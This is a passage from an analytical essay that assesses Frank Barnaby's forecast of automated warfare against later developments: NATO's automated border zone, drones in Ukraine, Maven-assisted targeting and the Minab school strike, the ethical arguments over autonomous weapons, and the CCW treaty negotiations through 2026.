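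Barnaby's remedy is also somewhat at odds with his diagnosis. If NATO was so weak that it would lose within weeks, Moscow had little reason to fear a NATO invasion, and NATO could not reassure it much by giving up tanks. The figures Boserup collected showed an overwhelming Soviet lead in tanks. Moscow did have reason to fear NATO's nuclear weapons and the new plans for deep strikes. The most useful part of the proposal was therefore probably its advice on what NATO should not buy.

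### The same sensors and missiles

Barnaby's alternative needs much of the technology whose spread worried him. To stop tank divisions without tanks of their own, infantry need very good missiles and early warning of where the enemy tanks are. Many supporters of defensive postures expected advances in electronics to help them, because a small missile in a ditch could now do what had once required a tank or an aircraft. Afheldt's design relied on scattered soldiers, but others proposed a belt of largely automatic fire along the border, the one defensive use that SIPRI had warned against in 1974.

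Barnaby's plan would limit the weapons' range but not their autonomy. A short-range missile that selects its own target cannot threaten Moscow, but it is as incapable of regret as a long-range one. The fighting would also take place among NATO's own civilians. A defender, unlike an attacker, can evacuate some of them and knows roughly where the rest are, but in a country as crowded as West Germany, refugees would soon have filled the roads.

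NATO is now planning something similar. SpaceWar reported in January 2026 that the alliance plans an automated zone along its borders with Russia. According to General Thomas Lowin, NATO's deputy chief of staff for operations, sensors would detect enemy forces and activate drones, semi-autonomous combat vehicles, robots and air defences, without relying on soldiers on the ground. Khomenko calls it the Eastern Flank Deterrence Line in *NATO Prepares High-Tech No Man's Zone on Its Eastern Border*. Troops would fight a more traditional battle behind this buffer, so NATO would keep the other forces that Barnaby wanted it to give up. Lowin said that decisions to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility". That could mean that a person approves each shot, or only that somebody answers for the system afterwards.

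### Few reviews

There is little record of how the book was received. *Publishers Weekly* found the case for defensive deterrence persuasive, but its notice is a single paragraph for the book trade and mentions none of the objections. Albert Bottoms reviewed the book in the summer of 1987 for the *Naval War College Review*, a professional military journal. A bookseller's listing shows a book-club edition, which suggests that the publisher hoped for general readers.

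Specialists seem to have relied on other writers for the proposal. Dean's survey of alternative defence, published about a year after the book, cites Boserup, Afheldt, Unterseher and many others in its 23 notes, but not Barnaby. This is only one article, but it fits the impression that Barnaby was explaining to the public an idea that others had developed in more detail.

On Goodreads the book has only five ratings. The reader who reviewed it there calls Barnaby's closing recommendations for NATO "great" but thinks they were ignored. Even if the book was ignored, the idea received some attention. In 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and helicopters to make surprise attacks and large offensives harder. The Pact collapsed soon afterwards, and most of Europe lost interest in the subject.

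## How well did the book anticipate the debate over autonomous weapons?

Barnaby's forecast was for some time between 2006 and 2016, but no war in that decade was fought without soldiers. The United States and its allies had tens of thousands of troops in Iraq and Afghanistan for much of that time. The drones used there were mostly remotely piloted, and a person on the ground decided when they fired.

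Parts of the forecast had come true. Satellites and drones did much of the searching, and armies had missiles that could follow a tank by themselves after launch. But machines carried out all four of SIPRI's phases without human help only in a few narrow jobs, mostly defensive. Some warships had guns that could detect an incoming missile, fire at it and correct their own aim, because a sailor would be too slow. The US Navy already had a weapon of this kind in service when Barnaby wrote, the CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. By 2016 warfare was much closer to SIPRI's cautious 1974 forecast, with full automation only in restricted areas, than to Barnaby's.

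Barnaby was more accurate about the pressure to automate. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote General John Murray of the US Army, who asked an academy audience in 2021 whether a person could pick out targets in a swarm of robots and make a hundred separate decisions. He added, "Is it even necessary to have a human in the loop?" The Pentagon was by then planning to link the sensors and weapons of all its services in one network, partly because officials thought future battles might allow only minutes or seconds for decisions that had taken days.

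### Jamming and the drones in Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have come to rely on small, cheap drones. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has attributed most of a year's casualties there to drones. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) cites an October 2026 *New York Times* report that drones had made tanks, armoured personnel carriers and helicopters largely obsolete at the front. Barnaby expected much the same of tanks, though other observers of the war still see a crucial role for them.

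Most of these drones still have a human pilot, who watches a video feed and steers by radio. A jammer near the target can cut that link in the last few hundred metres. One remedy is to unroll a thin optical cable behind the drone, which radio jammers cannot affect. Another is to put a computer on board. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone flies the rest of the way by itself.

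SIPRI's 1974 warning about jamming was reasonable for a system as spread out as Igloo White. In Ukraine, jamming has had nearly the opposite effect, because a computer small enough to fit inside the weapon can work without a radio link.

A drone that only finishes an attack on a target its pilot has chosen is a guided weapon, not yet an autonomous one. But the remaining step is fairly small, because a drone that can follow one truck through its camera has much of the equipment it would need to look for trucks on its own. If an enemy jams the drone's link to its pilot earlier in the flight, the owner has a reason to let the drone search for targets itself.

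None of this has removed people from the battlefield. Both sides still need large numbers of infantry to hold ground, as the Goodreads reviewer of Barnaby's book said armies always would. It has not kept the war away from civilians either. Deen reports that in November 2026 drone attacks across Ukraine had damaged homes, hospitals and schools and left some 80,000 households and businesses without heat. Better recognition software would not prevent such damage if the people who sent the drones meant to hit those places.

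### A thousand targets in a day

The other recent case is closer to the automated command that Barnaby described. Maven, which the software company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon, combines data from many sources and proposes targets. People approve the targets, and ordinary aircraft and missiles attack them. In SIPRI's terms, machines do most of the first phase and part of the second.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 90 seconds. Officers may have spent longer than that on each target, since several people can work at once and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before. Still, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) had already quoted a description of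 users of such systems approving targets in a "rapid staccato", signing off as many as 80 an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each.

One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. The cause is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at the time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

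More than one of these explanations could be true. If the records about the building were out of date, the software could have worked as intended and still proposed a school as a target. Requiring an officer's approval would then have helped only if the officer had newer information and enough time to look at it. The reports of ignored warnings, if they are right, suggest that somebody did have newer information. The case for blaming automation therefore rests more on a process that moved too fast for anyone to catch an old mistake, and less on a machine mistaking children for soldiers. But this is still a guess until the Pentagon publishes its inquiry.

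Minab was a different kind of failure from the sensor error that Barnaby's question about distinction suggests. An attacker can wrongly list a civilian site as a military target in its database long before any sensor observes it.

### Can a machine obey the law better than a soldier?

In the debate after 2000, some critics answered no to Barnaby's question. Renic and Schwarz summarise the argument of Noel Sharkey and Lucy Suchman, two academics who study robots and technology, that autonomous weapons lack the abilities needed to comply with distinction or proportionality. Proportionality prohibits attacks likely to harm civilians excessively compared with the military gain. It is probably the harder rule for a machine to follow, because no camera can measure how much a particular bridge matters that day or how many lives that is worth, and an attacker has to judge both.

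Defenders of autonomous weapons replied that the weapons need not obey the law of war perfectly, since soldiers break it too. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that engineers can build robots without the emotions that cloud soldiers' judgement. In 2021 an American commission on AI and national security concluded that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law, "if properly designed, tested, and used".

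Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, made the case more strongly in 2023. He described how human judgement fails through faults such as overconfidence, stereotyping and a preference for evidence that confirms existing beliefs. He argued that training does not reliably correct these faults and that combat makes reasoning worse. He concluded that warfare without human control would probably cause less unnecessary death, since "humans are the problem, not the solution." He also wrote that recognising a combatant or a surrender involves "little more than object recognition".

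Barnaby believed that battle had become unbearable, which is one of the premises of this argument, since soldiers under that strain are unlikely to be careful about whom they shoot. But he seems to have used the point to explain why armies would want machines. No surviving account of the book describes him considering that the machines might also behave better than soldiers.

Schwarz and Renic accept that soldiers are deeply flawed, but object that Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. Real systems learn from limited data, some of it synthetic or unsuitable, and may fail when the battlefield looks different from that data. The objection is fair but may not last, because AI systems are improving quickly and an army can collect better data.

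Their objection to the phrase about object recognition should remain valid longer. A machine can learn to recognise a tank in a desert, but a man with a rifle in a village is much harder because two identical images may call for opposite decisions. Heller's argument is therefore quite persuasive for weapons that target tanks, ships or aircraft away from civilians, and much weaker for weapons that target people. Settling the rest would require records of wrongful killings by soldiers and by machines in similar conditions, which armies have little reason to publish.

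Governments now also use the defenders' argument. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons have big advantages under the law of war and that there was no convincing case for new restrictions.

### Killing without hatred

The obvious weakness in Barnaby's worry about nonchalant machines is that a machine, like a land mine, cannot be nonchalant. Heller similarly complains that later critics talk as if a weapon decides to kill, when it only carries out the targeting rules that people gave it. The ethicist Deane Baker agrees that people always make the decision, and sees autonomous weapons as tools that people can use well or badly.

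*Crimes of Dispassion* raises a version of Barnaby's worry that largely avoids this objection, because it is about people. Renic and Schwarz point out that many of the worst atrocities were orderly, not outbursts of rage. Officials put people into a category, treated everyone in it as a target and divided the work so that nobody felt responsible for the result. One of their examples is the British campaign against Boer guerrillas in South Africa, where commanders organised sweeps like a sporting shoot and counted the weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded.

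They argue that autonomous weapons encourage this kind of killing in two ways. First, the weapon sorts people by data, so it treats the target as a member of a category and gives him no chance to show that he does not belong in it. The lawyer Christof Heyns had earlier made a related point about dignity, that a person facing a machine has no way "of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". Second, the people who run the system lose the habit of judging and come to approve what it proposes, so that killing becomes routine.

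Defenders reply that soldiers already fire at places without knowing who is there, as in "reconnaissance by fire", when troops shoot at a likely hiding place to see whether anyone shoots back. They also point out that the victim of an artillery shell cannot appeal to anyone's humanity either. Heller's main objection is that an argument from dignity would forbid autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. Cappuccio and colleagues, whom Renic and Schwarz also cite, count the absence of regret as a benefit, because a soldier who does not have to kill is spared the moral injury of killing.

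That last reply presents what Barnaby feared as a benefit. It accounts for the harm regret does to soldiers, but not for the unlawful killings that the prospect of regret may prevent.

The historical evidence also has limits. People carried out the campaign in South Africa without autonomous weapons, so it shows that orderly killing is dangerous, but not that machines make it worse. The rapid approvals in systems like Maven are better evidence for the claim about lost judgement. A person was in charge in those cases, which also weakens the argument that keeping a person in charge would solve the problem. Heller and his critics agree that human supervision is not a complete solution.

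So Barnaby anticipated two of the later debate's main arguments, though in a less developed form. There is no good evidence that he influenced it. Renic and Schwarz name earlier forerunners, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about using people as the cogs of a machine, and the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote in 1959 to a pilot tormented by his part in the bombing of Hiroshima. Barnaby's moral worry was already more than thirty years old when he published it, so the later writers could easily have come to it without him.

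### Definitions, blame and control

In the later debate, states had to define autonomous weapons before they could regulate them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the law of war, defined them as weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and many people use this definition. It is simple but so broad that it seems to cover the CAPTOR mine, which troubled hardly anyone. Heller uses such old weapons to argue that the new ones are nothing special. Schwarz and Renic answer that a mine waiting for submarines attacks a very narrow class of targets, while an AI system may choose among people using many characteristics at once.

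The same definition excludes Maven as US forces reportedly use it, because a person approves each target. A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore not cover a system that proposes a thousand targets a day.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that when a machine kills the wrong person, there may be nobody to hold responsible, because the commander did not intend the death, the programmer could not foresee it, and punishing the weapon makes no sense. Baker's view implies that the people who chose to use the weapon should be held responsible. That works well when a commander sends a weapon somewhere obviously unsuitable, but less well when it fails in a way that nobody could have expected. *Byte* had already raised the question of responsibility in 1985. It arises even when people are involved in the process, as at Minab, where the blame could fall on whoever kept the records, whoever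 approved the strike, the commanders who set the pace or the companies that supplied the software.

People demand human control partly to prevent such gaps. Almost every government now accepts some form of it, but they disagree about what it means. A Pentagon directive of 2012 required that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for weapons that pick their own targets if commanders exercise appropriate judgment beforehand. Austria wants humans always to remain in control and wants a treaty that sets the limits. Russia also calls human control important, but says each state should decide what form it takes.

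### Thirteen years of talks

Barnaby's remedy was a different kind of army, while later campaigners wanted a treaty on the weapons themselves. They took the idea to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with separate protocols for particular weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the convention's members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal group of government experts.

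In 2023 the members told this group to work out "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The phrase let states discuss the contents of a treaty without agreeing that there would be one. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025, 42 states called the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and that more than 70 had done so a year later.

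The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' machine-made transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that the law of war applies, requires human judgement and control, and lists ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable. He called it "a monumental result", but Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs.

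The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so the states spent the week in informal talks. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports the campaign's count at the halfway point, 98 of the 128 states taking part. But the convention works by consensus, so in practice any member can veto a proposal.

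Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the talks from the point of view of someone who wanted a treaty. The majority first planned to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, it replaced "protocol" with "instrument", which might not be binding. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028.

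The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". By the end of November 2026, states had agreed on much of the substance, at least in general terms, and had two more years to turn it into a text, but they had not agreed that the text would be binding.

A treaty has a better chance in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and gives no state a veto. In October 2026, 163 states backed its latest resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Such resolutions do not bind states, but a majority could start negotiations through the Assembly or hold them outside the UN.

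Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states that most want binding rules are increasingly willing to leave the convention if it stays blocked. His precedent is the Oslo Process, in which like-minded governments negotiated a ban on cluster bombs, the weapons that American jets had scattered over the Ho Chi Minh trail. They finished in 2008, after less than two years. The United States and Russia never joined, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine.
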